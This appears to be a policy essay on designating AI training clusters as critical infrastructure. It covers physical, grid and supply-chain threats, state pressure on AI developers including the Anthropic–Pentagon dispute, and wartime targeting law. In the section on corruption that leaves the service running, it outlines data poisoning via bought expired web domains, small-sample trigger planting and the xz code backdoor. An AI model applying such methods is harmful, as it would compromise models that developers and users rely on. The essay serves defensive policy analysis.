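Insiders are harder to stop. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders. A cooling technician or a tenant's engineer with permission to delete checkpoints can do a lot of damage in an ordinary working day. The EU's and Australia's staff checks might catch the technician but usually would not apply to the engineer.

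A digital attacker may not have to enter the building. In 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data centre used by Russian military, energy and telecommunications companies. At the example cluster, an intruder with enough access could erase the checkpoints and any backups connected to the same network, so at least one copy of the checkpoints should be kept offline.

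Saboteurs can also tamper with equipment before it arrives. American data centres buy power distribution units, cooling controllers and fire suppression controls from a few vendors whose own suppliers are hard to trace. Some circuit boards, optical parts and liquid cooling components come from China. A modified cooling controller could work normally for two years and then shut down the pumps.

Duties to check suppliers, such as those in the EU's NIS2, directly address sabotage through suppliers, as would the power Britain has proposed over risky vendors. Both work best when somebody already suspects the vendor, because hidden changes to a chip or its built-in software can pass an ordinary inspection. An operator may need an intelligence agency to tell it where to look.

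### The substation next door

An attacker can stop the example cluster by cutting off its power supply. In April 2013, gunmen cut fibre-optic cables near the Metcalf substation in California and then shot at its transformers, disabling 17 of them. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took 27 days. If the example cluster had depended on that substation alone, waiting for the repairs would have cost $259 million.

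After Metcalf, American regulators made grid companies identify and protect their most important substations. But the requirement covers only substations whose loss could destabilise the wider grid, so one that mainly serves a single data centre may not qualify. Designating the cluster would not change this unless the law also covered the equipment the cluster depends on.

Water has the same problem. According to the American Security Project, the largest data centres can draw up to 5 million gallons a day, often from municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with few IT staff. In 2023 Iranian hackers forced one small Pennsylvania water system to switch to manual operation. No federal body is responsible for both the water supply and the data centre that needs it, so the data centre operator's best protection is probably to store water on site or use a cooling system that needs little.

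Fibre cuts do less harm to training. If all the chips and data are on one site, a run can continue without an outside connection, although the tenant's researchers may be unable to monitor it. A site that is serving users, or training a model jointly with other sites, would have to stop or slow down.

### How a cluster can destabilise the grid

A cluster can also endanger the grid. A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. If the example cluster suddenly disconnects, power stations are still producing 300 MW that nobody is using, and voltage and frequency rise until the stations reduce their output. A large grid can absorb the loss of one such site, but data centres in the same area often react to the same disturbance, so several can disconnect at once.

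When data centers disconnect from the grid, their own protective equipment is usually the cause. EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* explains that backup systems can switch a whole site to batteries or generators when lightning or a fallen branch makes the voltage dip for a fraction of a second. The switch protects the chips, and the operator doesn't regard it as a fault.

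In July 2024, a fault on one power line in Northern Virginia cut data centre demand by about 1,500 MW. Some backup systems had counted repeated voltage dips and then stayed disconnected until staff switched them back by hand. On 22 July 2026 it happened again in the same area, with a loss of 3,800 MW, equal to almost thirteen example clusters. PJM, the regional grid operator, called it the largest such event in its history (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, puts the loss at about 3,000 MW and thinks the 2024 event shows why binding rules are coming.

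The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, issued a warning on 4 May, before the July event. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) is only the third Level 3 alert in NERC's 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). In 2025, NERC had asked grid companies about large computing loads and found that most lacked adequate procedures for them. An earlier version of the alert (NERC, 2026) noted that planning studies had failed to predict the losses.

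NERC also found that power demand at some sites swings. This is a particular risk with training, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that sudden drops and large swings develop within seconds, so grid operators have little or no time to respond. The fixes therefore have to be in place beforehand.

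The alert asked grid companies to take seven "essential actions", covering how they model, test, monitor and protect these connections. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the actions are not mandatory and that a company faces no penalty for ignoring them. Grid companies also cannot reprogram a data centre's backup system.

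NERC has proposed a new category of "computational load entity", which would let it register large computing sites and apply standards to them directly. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent the federal energy regulator proposals on computing loads in November. PJM had been considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. An operator may resist such a rule because it has billions of dollars of chips to protect, while disconnecting mostly harms everyone else.

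An attacker could cause the same instability on purpose. The American Security Project warns that hackers who controlled when a data centre's work ran could make the site's power demand jump or fall by more than 100 MW. At the example cluster, an intruder might do this by repeatedly pausing and restarting the training run.

The risk of a blackout is the best conventional argument for treating a training cluster as critical infrastructure, because a blackout, unlike a delayed model, would affect the public at once. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) adds that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid on which it depends, so a failure of one could worsen a failure of the other. But the remedy is an electrical standard for large computing loads, which regulators can write without designating the cluster as critical.

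### Corruption that leaves the service running

The attacks described so far stop the cluster or make its power use visibly erratic. An attacker who corrupts the training data or code can leave every chip running and every gauge reading normal. ARI warns that a system attacked in this way can seem to perform well while malicious code spreads through the services that depend on it.

Training data is exposed because much of it comes from websites that anyone can edit or buy. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired web addresses to tamper with 0.01 per cent of either of two large image collections. Whoever buys an expired address can change what is there, and developers who later download the collection get the altered version. The experiments with 250 malicious documents suggested that a small amount of altered data may be enough to plant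 a trigger.

Attackers can also get in through code. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigated logins that were taking about half a second too long on a test machine and found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. Whoever planted it had spent more than two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained xz. The backdoor was not aimed at AI training, but AI clusters run on Linux and much other free software, and no infrastructure regulator supervises the volunteers who write it.

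Insiders can disrupt training more directly. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with a research team's model training. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance denied reports of much larger losses and said its commercial models were unaffected. The intern already had access to the systems, so a fence or a criminal record check would have done little to prevent the interference.

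The cost depends on how long the corruption stays hidden. If the example tenant discovers after 30 days that someone altered its training code on the first day, it has to repeat $288 million of work, compared with at most $400,000 after a power cut. The tenant might never find out, because a change that makes a model slightly worse looks much like a research idea that didn't work.

Infrastructure rules barely address tampering with a model's training. The proposed American reporting rule covers a substantial loss of integrity, so the tenant would have to report an intruder who had rewritten its training code. But if poisoned data came from a public website, nobody broke in, and the tenant may have nothing to report. Duties on the operator do not help either, because it normally does not know what data the tenant is using.

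The tenant is the one that can take useful precautions. It can keep tamper-proof records of the data and code used in each run, and require a second person to approve code changes. It can also keep some older checkpoints, and repeat short stretches of training on separate machines to see whether the results roughly match. A legislature that wants these measures should therefore put them in a law on AI developers.

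### What designation could add

The state can help against the more visible kinds of sabotage in ways that the operator cannot buy. This help also carries less risk of leaks than help against theft, because police patrols, air defences and spare transformers can all stay outside the building.

Air defence is the clearest example, but a government has a limited supply of interceptors. If RUSI is right that Iran wanted to exhaust that supply, promising an air-defence battery to every designated cluster would help the attacker. A government would do better to reserve interceptors for a few sites and expect tenants at the others to rely on checkpoint copies stored far away. In countries at peace, warnings and ordinary policing are likely to be more useful than air defence.

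Spare parts are a cheaper form of help. American utilities have pooled spare transformers since 2006 under a scheme that lets members buy one after a terrorist attack. The scheme is for utilities, so an operator that owns its substation would need a similar arrangement. Designation could help organise one, or give the operator priority under the Defense Production Act. But priority would make another customer, possibly a hospital, wait longer. Requiring the operator to buy a spare in advance would be fairer, since the earlier arithmetic suggests it can easily afford one.

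Power priority is the benefit that training clusters deserve least. A hospital needs electricity throughout a shortage, while a cluster's tenant can save a checkpoint and resume later. The cluster needs only enough power to shut down in an orderly way and protect its equipment. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers of at least 75 MW to be able to disconnect in a grid emergency, and critical infrastructure designation should not override such rules. Clusters have a better claim to priority while they are serving hospitals or emergency services.

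### Do public lists help attackers?

One objection to designation is that it gives attackers a list of targets. An enemy with twenty drones and several hundred similar-looking data centres to choose from would benefit from knowing which ones the government values most.

The usual reply is that big clusters are impossible to hide. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, which reported that it had not been publicly known. In most countries an attacker could find the largest clusters without spies, using satellite photographs, building permits and company announcements.

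That answers the objection for addresses, but not for the other information a list might contain. A satellite photograph can't show that the operator has no spare transformer or that the only other copy of the checkpoints is in a warehouse across town. Even the ranking of sites is useful to an attacker, because the most important site may look ordinary.

A government can publish the criteria for designation and the duties that follow, so that the public can judge them, while keeping the names of individual sites confidential. Australia's private declarations show this is possible. The government still has to tell the operator, tenant, utility and local emergency services about the designation, and an independent inspector should be able to check that the duties are being met. Details of weak points, like the forensic records of a theft, should stay with the company wherever possible.

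## Judging the pressure toward state control of AI companies

A government gains more ways to pressure a company when it sends the company secret warnings, posts police outside its data centre and can give it orders in an emergency. Some critics fear that designation would move AI gradually toward state control, and some people would welcome that. But control comes in degrees, most of them well short of a takeover.

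### Degrees of control

| Degree | What the state can do | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Offer warnings and standards that the company may ignore | CISA's free inspections |
| Regulation | Set general rules in advance and fine companies that break them | Security standards for the grid |
| Binding orders | Tell one company to do something or to stop | The June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models |
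| Ownership | Hold shares, perhaps with votes or a veto | 9.9 per cent of Intel |
| State-run project | Decide what to build, direct the staff and keep the results | The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb |

A company does not have to pass through these degrees in order. A government that owned 5 per cent of the tenant's shares, with no special rights, would have less say over the example cluster than one that could order the operator to switch it off. But a "golden share" can carry a veto over certain decisions, whatever its size. The US government has held one in US Steel since 2025 and can use it to stop the company moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh.

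Public ownership of AI companies came under debate in June 2026, when President Trump told reporters he liked the idea of a public stake in large AI companies, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). OpenAI then proposed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, according to reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill that, according to Tom's Hardware, would put half the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the Sanders bill and warned against government stakes (Ma, 2026). None of these proposals depends on critical infrastructure status.

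### How designation could add to the pressure

A company that relies on secret intelligence depends on the officials who decide what to share. To reach the highest security levels, the tenant of the example cluster might also need state vetting and encryption equipment that only governments and their contractors can get. Officials could hint that they would withdraw this help unless the tenant cooperated on something unrelated.

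Joseph Nacchio, a former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, similarly claimed that the National Security Agency withheld contracts after Qwest refused in 2001 to join a surveillance programme he considered illegal. Nobody has proved this, and Nacchio raised it while defending himself against insider trading charges, on which a jury convicted him. But much of the evidence was classified, so outsiders could not easily have confirmed the claim even if it was true.

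Emergency powers that remain in law are a bigger concern, because governments use them for purposes their drafters did not intend. Amid worries about foreign sabotage, Congress gave the Pentagon a power to exclude risky suppliers in 2010 and a broader one in 2018. In 2026 the Pentagon used both against an American company that had refused a contract term. Leaving a power out of the law gives only limited protection, though. In April 2025 the British Parliament passed a law in one day that let ministers direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner planned to close its blast furnaces.

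An agency that both regulates a company and buys from it can use one role to get what it wants in the other. The Pentagon already holds both roles in the defence industrial base, where it is the lead agency. Lockheed Martin has private shareholders, but it makes more than 70 per cent of its sales to the US government and mostly builds what the government orders.

AI developers have been much less dependent on government customers. ARI cites $675 million in AI-related federal contracts in August 2023, up almost 150 per cent in a year. That is about a quarter of a year's rent for the example cluster. Today's total is probably much larger. A government can also put pressure on a developer through private contractors that use the developer's models.

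Security costs could make state control easier by reducing the number of AI companies. Suppose the strictest protections cost $200 million a year at any site, regardless of its size. That would be 7 per cent of the example operator's rent but 73 per cent of the rent at a site a tenth the size. Some smaller developers would sell their businesses, and a government can control three companies more easily than thirty. But few companies can afford an $11 billion cluster, so security rules would reduce the number of companies mainly if they also covered much smaller sites.

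### Most designated companies have stayed private

The US government has classed American banks, telephone companies and energy companies as critical infrastructure since 1998, and it has not taken over JPMorgan, AT&T or ExxonMobil.

The exceptions followed disasters. Two months after the September 11 attacks, Congress made airport security screening a federal job. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the government took almost 80 per cent of the insurer AIG and about 61 per cent of General Motors, and it had sold its shares in both by the end of 2013. Both companies needed rescuing, and the government would have had the same reasons to rescue them if nobody had called them critical.

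This record is only partly reassuring, because some officials may expect AI to decide the balance of military power, which officials did not expect of banks or pipelines. Nuclear technology is a closer comparison, and Congress began with a state monopoly on it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept reactors and their fuel under government ownership, and companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954.

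### The railways in 1917 and the steel mills in 1952

When the United States entered the First World War, its railways could not cope with the traffic. Loaded freight cars piled up on the way to the eastern ports, and cities ran short of coal. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 army funding act, which Congress had passed before the country entered the war and which let the president take over transport systems in wartime.

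The railway owners kept their property but lost control of how it was run. In March 1918 Congress promised them compensation based on their average income over three earlier years, and required the government to hand the railways back within 21 months of the peace treaty. The government returned them in March 1920.

President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 because he feared that a strike would leave the army in Korea short of weapons. But he had no statute like Wilson's. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to settle strikes and had decided against it. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in June, less than eight weeks after the seizure, and the workers then went on strike for 53 days.

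In both cases, the president acted because of a war and the threat of a breakdown, and the outcome depended on the laws Congress had already passed. The same would probably be true of a training cluster. A broad emergency power attached to designation would matter far more than the designation itself.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon are the best recent test of pressure on an AI developer, though they did not involve critical infrastructure status. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous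 warfare. These facts, and most of the chronology that follows, come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. The Pentagon replied that no vendor should have a veto over what the armed forces may lawfully do.

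On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

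Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon made the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the designations as unprecedented, and Anthropic says they have cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

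Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote the Pentagon's justification, arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. He also mentioned that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. Anthropic answered that it could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it, and that its restrictions were only written terms. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which is strange if he suspected the company of sabotage.

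Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws required it to, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company in August. A month later, a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes that decision in detail.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
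|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Failure to give notice first | Violated the company's rights | Harmless, because Anthropic could respond later |
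| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The rulings' readings of the two laws are compatible, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the narrower one. The rulings conflict over why the Pentagon acted. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them in public. The Washington majority thought Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term was reason enough. It also pointed out that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, so the Pentagon could not avoid relying on the company by keeping an old version.

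Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deception and subversion, and thought it did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Thayer (2026), who supports the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin's decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does not justify forbidding a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts.

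On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

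The designation under the 2018 law stands for now, and the Pentagon is moving away from Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. In September its technology chief said about 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved off them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

The government also pressured Anthropic through export law. On 12 June it ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The government withdrew the order at the end of the month. It had also asked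 OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Would critical infrastructure status have made a difference?

The government did all this without designating anything as critical infrastructure, so keeping AI off the list would not protect a company from coercion. Whether designation would have made things worse is less clear. Suppose the tenant of the example cluster had the same dispute after the United States had created a critical infrastructure sector for AI.

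The designation would have made the threat to use the Defense Production Act slightly more credible, because that act covers the protection of critical infrastructure. Officials could also have removed the tenant from their councils or stopped sending it warnings. All of this would have added little to a ban on working with the entire federal government.

The critical-infrastructure label might have helped the tenant in court. The government would have had more trouble explaining why the tenant was a threat if it had formally declared the tenant's work vital. Judge Lin held a similar contradiction against the government, noting that officials were discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on its Mythos model while calling the company a risk. But the label might not have persuaded the Washington majority, which read the 2018 law as allowing a supplier to be both vital and risky.

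An American sector designation would not have given the tenant a right to a hearing. The protections Anthropic relied on came from the Constitution and procurement law. Section 3252, for example, requires the defense secretary to find in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and to notify Congress. A detailed designation law could contain similar protections or weaken them, as Australia did when it exempted its emergency powers from the main judicial review statute. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so a developer in the same dispute there would have to rely on its contract.

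My best guess is that the bare American label would have changed little either way.

### Should there be a single national project?

Some people want the state to take control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start a project to build superintelligence. He thought private companies could not keep the technology from Chinese spies and could not be trusted to command it. He imagined the government working with the companies much as it does with big defence contractors, rather than buying them, and the researchers working in secure facilities.

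In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI examined how such a project might work. It concluded that the developers and their data centres were badly exposed to spies and saboteurs, and that security had to come first because it would be hard to add later. It also warned that whoever controlled the project could gain enormous power. Ackerman (2026) makes a different case for public control, from the left, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not control something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction.

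Some free-market writers oppose state control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that they are always wrong. Governments took control of nuclear technology, and few people regret that they restricted the sale of plutonium.

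The most useful analysis is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The paper examines what would change if Western countries merged their leading AI developers into one. The answer depends on three effects.

Merging would end the race between American companies, which gives them a reason to cut corners, but it might alarm China into racing harder. The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project could concentrate guards and vetted staff at a few sites, but foreign spies would focus on those sites too, and one successful theft could take everything.

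Forethought worries most that a single AI project would concentrate power. When several developers compete, customers and employees can leave one for another, and officials can check one company's claims against another's. A single project would remove most of these checks, whether an official or a chief executive ran it. Forethought therefore tentatively concludes that merging the developers would be a mistake.

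The Anthropic dispute supports this concern. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had other customers, and the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. In a single project, neither would have had an alternative. People who objected to a use of the model would have had to persuade their superiors or resign.

Under ARI's plan for designation, a lead agency would coordinate the sector and Congress would let the executive set minimum security standards, but the companies would remain private and decide what to train. This compromise would give the government some of the security of a national project and still leave it several developers to compare. Supporters of a national project would object that minimum standards will not keep out the most capable states, and the evidence on infrastructure rules suggests they are right about that.

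The government may also gain a lot of control without choosing a national project. *Soft Nationalization* (2024), by the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the United States would combine many partial controls rather than take ownership of AI companies. Events so far in 2026 fit that forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. The developers are still private, but the government has blacklisted one, restricted its models, asked another to hold back a release and talked about taking shares. Congress can vote on each new power separately without debating their combined effect.

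### When companies want the status

The opposite worry is that AI companies would use the status to get favours from the state. An industry the government has called vital can ask for faster permits, cheap loans, tax breaks and first place in the queue for electricity. It can also present local opposition to a data centre as a threat to national security.

A faster permit could be worth far more than the security duties cost. If it let the example cluster open three months early, the operator could collect almost $690 million in extra rent, at $2.75 billion a year. That would cover more than three years of the security programme imagined earlier, at $200 million a year, so even a company that disliked inspectors would have good reason to accept them.

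The British designation partly supports this worry. When ministers announced it in September 2024, they also welcomed a proposed £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire, and the binding security duties were still not law more than two years later. But British ministers wanted investment anyway, and in the United States President Trump ordered faster permits for data centres without making AI a critical infrastructure sector. Companies can win such favours without critical infrastructure status, although having it gives them another argument.

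Companies might also expect the government to rescue them if they ran out of money. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Sacks said there would be no federal bailout. OpenAI could still come to need one. Fortune (2026) cites internal company documents projecting losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. A government that had designated the company's data centres as critical infrastructure would find it harder to let them shut down.

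Favours from the state can lead to state ownership. Fortune also cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, that the Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20 companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the administration often took these stakes in return for federal money that originally came with no such condition. Intel, for example, had expected grants, but the government became a shareholder. Anyone who fears state control or handouts to industry should therefore want to keep subsidies out of a designation law.

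### Limits that would reduce the risk

A legislature can define the purpose of each power narrowly. The 2018 law caused trouble because its words "any person" and "manipulate" can cover a supplier that openly sets conditions on its product. A law on training clusters could limit orders to theft, sabotage and outside tampering. It could also state that refusing a contract, publishing a usage policy or criticising the government is not a security risk. Officials would lose some flexibility in unforeseen cases, but they could go back to the legislature, which can act within days in an emergency.

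Coercive powers should also expire unless the legislature renews them. The railways went back to their owners partly because Congress had set a deadline. However, it would be better to make legal protections for companies permanent. The 2015 information-sharing law has lapsed repeatedly, and each lapse left companies without that protection.

Court review helps only if it comes in time. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. The court was understandably reluctant to interfere with the armed forces during a war. But the Pentagon had given its staff 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products, so the deadline passed about three weeks before the judges ruled. Anthropic could therefore win the case after it had already lost the Pentagon as a customer.

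A designation law could require the government to notify the company before issuing any order that isn't urgent. Urgent orders could take effect at once but lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended them. The judge and a security-cleared lawyer for the company would need access to any secret evidence.

The agency that regulates the cluster should not be the one that buys the model. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because its job of promoting nuclear reactors conflicted with its job of regulating their safety. For training clusters, this is a reason to make CISA the lead agency rather than the Pentagon. The regulator should also be barred from trading lighter inspections for company shares or better contract terms.

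A weakness of separating the agencies is that the same president can give orders to both. On the day Trump told the government to stop using Claude, the agency that runs federal purchasing suspended access to it, and the Treasury and others followed within days. A civilian regulator would be just as exposed to such an order unless the law gave its decisions some independence. The law could, for instance, forbid the regulator to withdraw security help or tighten a company's duties without publishing a security finding that the company could challenge in court.

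## Judging the pressure toward military use and military targeting

People who warn that designation would militarize AI can mean three things. Armed forces might protect a civilian cluster, for example with air defences. They might use its computing power for their own work. Or an enemy might decide the cluster is worth attacking.

Military protection, military use and enemy targeting can each happen without the others. Iran struck Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026, although there is no public evidence that any armed force was using them. A government could also post soldiers outside the example cluster while its tenant trained only a customer service model. A designation law can provide for protection and encourage or forbid military use, but it can't control whether an enemy attacks.

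### What makes a data centre a lawful target

Once states are fighting, the law of armed conflict allows attacks on military objectives and forbids attacks on civilian objects. There is no category in between. The accepted definition of a military objective is in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and has two parts:

- The object makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use.
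- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the March strikes, explains that customary law binds them to the same basic rules. For a data centre, the words that usually matter are "use" (what it does now) and "purpose" (what it will do later).

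The table applies that analysis to the example cluster in a war.

| What the cluster is doing | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Training a commercial model | Civilian |
| Training a commercial model, after training one last year that the army now runs elsewhere | Civilian |
| Updating the army's model for current operations | Military objective, if stopping the work offers a definite advantage |
| Training a commercial model, with a contract to start military work next month | Disputed |

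The second row matters most for a training cluster. A site does not become a target just because it trained a model before the war, since destroying the site would not take the model away from the army. But developers keep updating their models, so a cluster could move from the second row to the third without outsiders noticing.

Lawyers disagree about the last row. Just Security holds that a contract between a company and the armed forces does not settle the question, because the site itself must serve the military or be certain to do so. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two West Point professors, argues that such a contract can be enough evidence of intended military use, and that exceptionally powerful computers may qualify as targets because an army could turn to them for extra capacity. Almost any frontier cluster fits that description. The professors warn against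 presuming that such sites are targets, but an enemy could still use their argument to justify an attack legally.

Lawyers also disagree about the legal effect of backups. The Lieber Institute article suggests that if the same data or computing is available elsewhere, destroying one site may not offer enough advantage to justify an attack. According to Just Security, an advantage usually remains but is smaller. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that the assessment must ignore backups. An operator therefore can't rely on backups for legal protection, even though they are useful for recovery.

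On the prevailing view, an attacker who is unsure whether a site is a military target must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant to "identify the role" of the data centres in supporting enemy forces, but an attacker has to establish that role before the attack.

The digital rights group SMEX argues that data centres should never be lawful targets. It cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. A blanket exemption would be simple to apply, but few armed forces would accept it because it would let an army run its targeting software from a protected building.

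### When one site serves civilians and soldiers

If an army uses 10,000 of the example cluster's 200,000 chips to plan operations, and stopping that work would give its enemy a definite advantage, the whole building is a military objective. The enemy must still apply the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

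The United States and Israel hold that an attacker that cannot hit the military part of a building separately need not count damage to the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the attacker must count that damage. On the ICRC's view, the 190,000 civilian chips weigh against the attack, and the attacker should use a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against the military servers, if that is feasible.

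On either view, the attacker has to consider harm to people in and around the building and foreseeable indirect harm, such as patients losing medical care. Mere inconvenience does not count, so in Just Security's example of people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts, the loss of access would matter only if it led to something like severe hunger.

Proportionality gives a training cluster less protection than a data centre that runs hospital systems, because the cluster may have only a few staff on site at night and no patient depends on it. Its main legal protection is its status as a civilian object, which it can lose if its operator accepts military work.

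Governments also have to take feasible precautions to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. South Korea has a separate data centre for defence, and Amazon has built self-contained modular data centres for the Pentagon. For the example cluster, the safest arrangement is to put military work in another building some distance away. Reserving a few racks for it in the same building would simplify the accounts but would do little to protect against a missile strike.

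Staff are a harder problem. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and UNIDIR asks whether running a data centre with both civilian and military uses could ever count as direct participation. Most of the technicians who keep the cooling running presumably never agreed to that risk.

### What the critical infrastructure label changes

Neither part of the Article 52 test refers to a site's status in domestic law, so designating the example cluster as critical infrastructure would neither make it a lawful target nor protect it from becoming one.

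The reasons a government gives for the designation could still be used as evidence that a cluster is a military target. If a minister announces that the cluster is vital to the armed forces, an enemy can quote that statement to justify an attack. A government that is mainly worried about theft or blackouts should say so and not give defence as a reason.

Military protection can also bring lawful targets to the site, because soldiers and air-defence weapons are military objectives wherever they are. Additional Protocol I lets a state place purely defensive weapons beside dams, dykes and nuclear power stations without making those weapons targets, but it has no such rule for data centres.

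The label is more useful in peacetime diplomacy. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace, and the UN General Assembly endorsed them. One norm is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that violate its obligations under international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public. Under other norms, states should protect their own critical infrastructure and respond to requests for help from countries whose critical infrastructure is under attack.

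A follow-up report in 2021 left each state to decide which infrastructure it considers critical. A public designation would therefore help a government invoke the norms, because other states could not plausibly claim they didn't know it considered training clusters critical. A secret designation would not give them that notice, but the government could do so by publishing its criteria without naming the sites.

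The norm on requests for help may be the most practical. If the example cluster's weights were being copied to a server in a third country, the government could cite the norm in asking that country to disconnect it. The third country could still refuse, but it would have to explain why.

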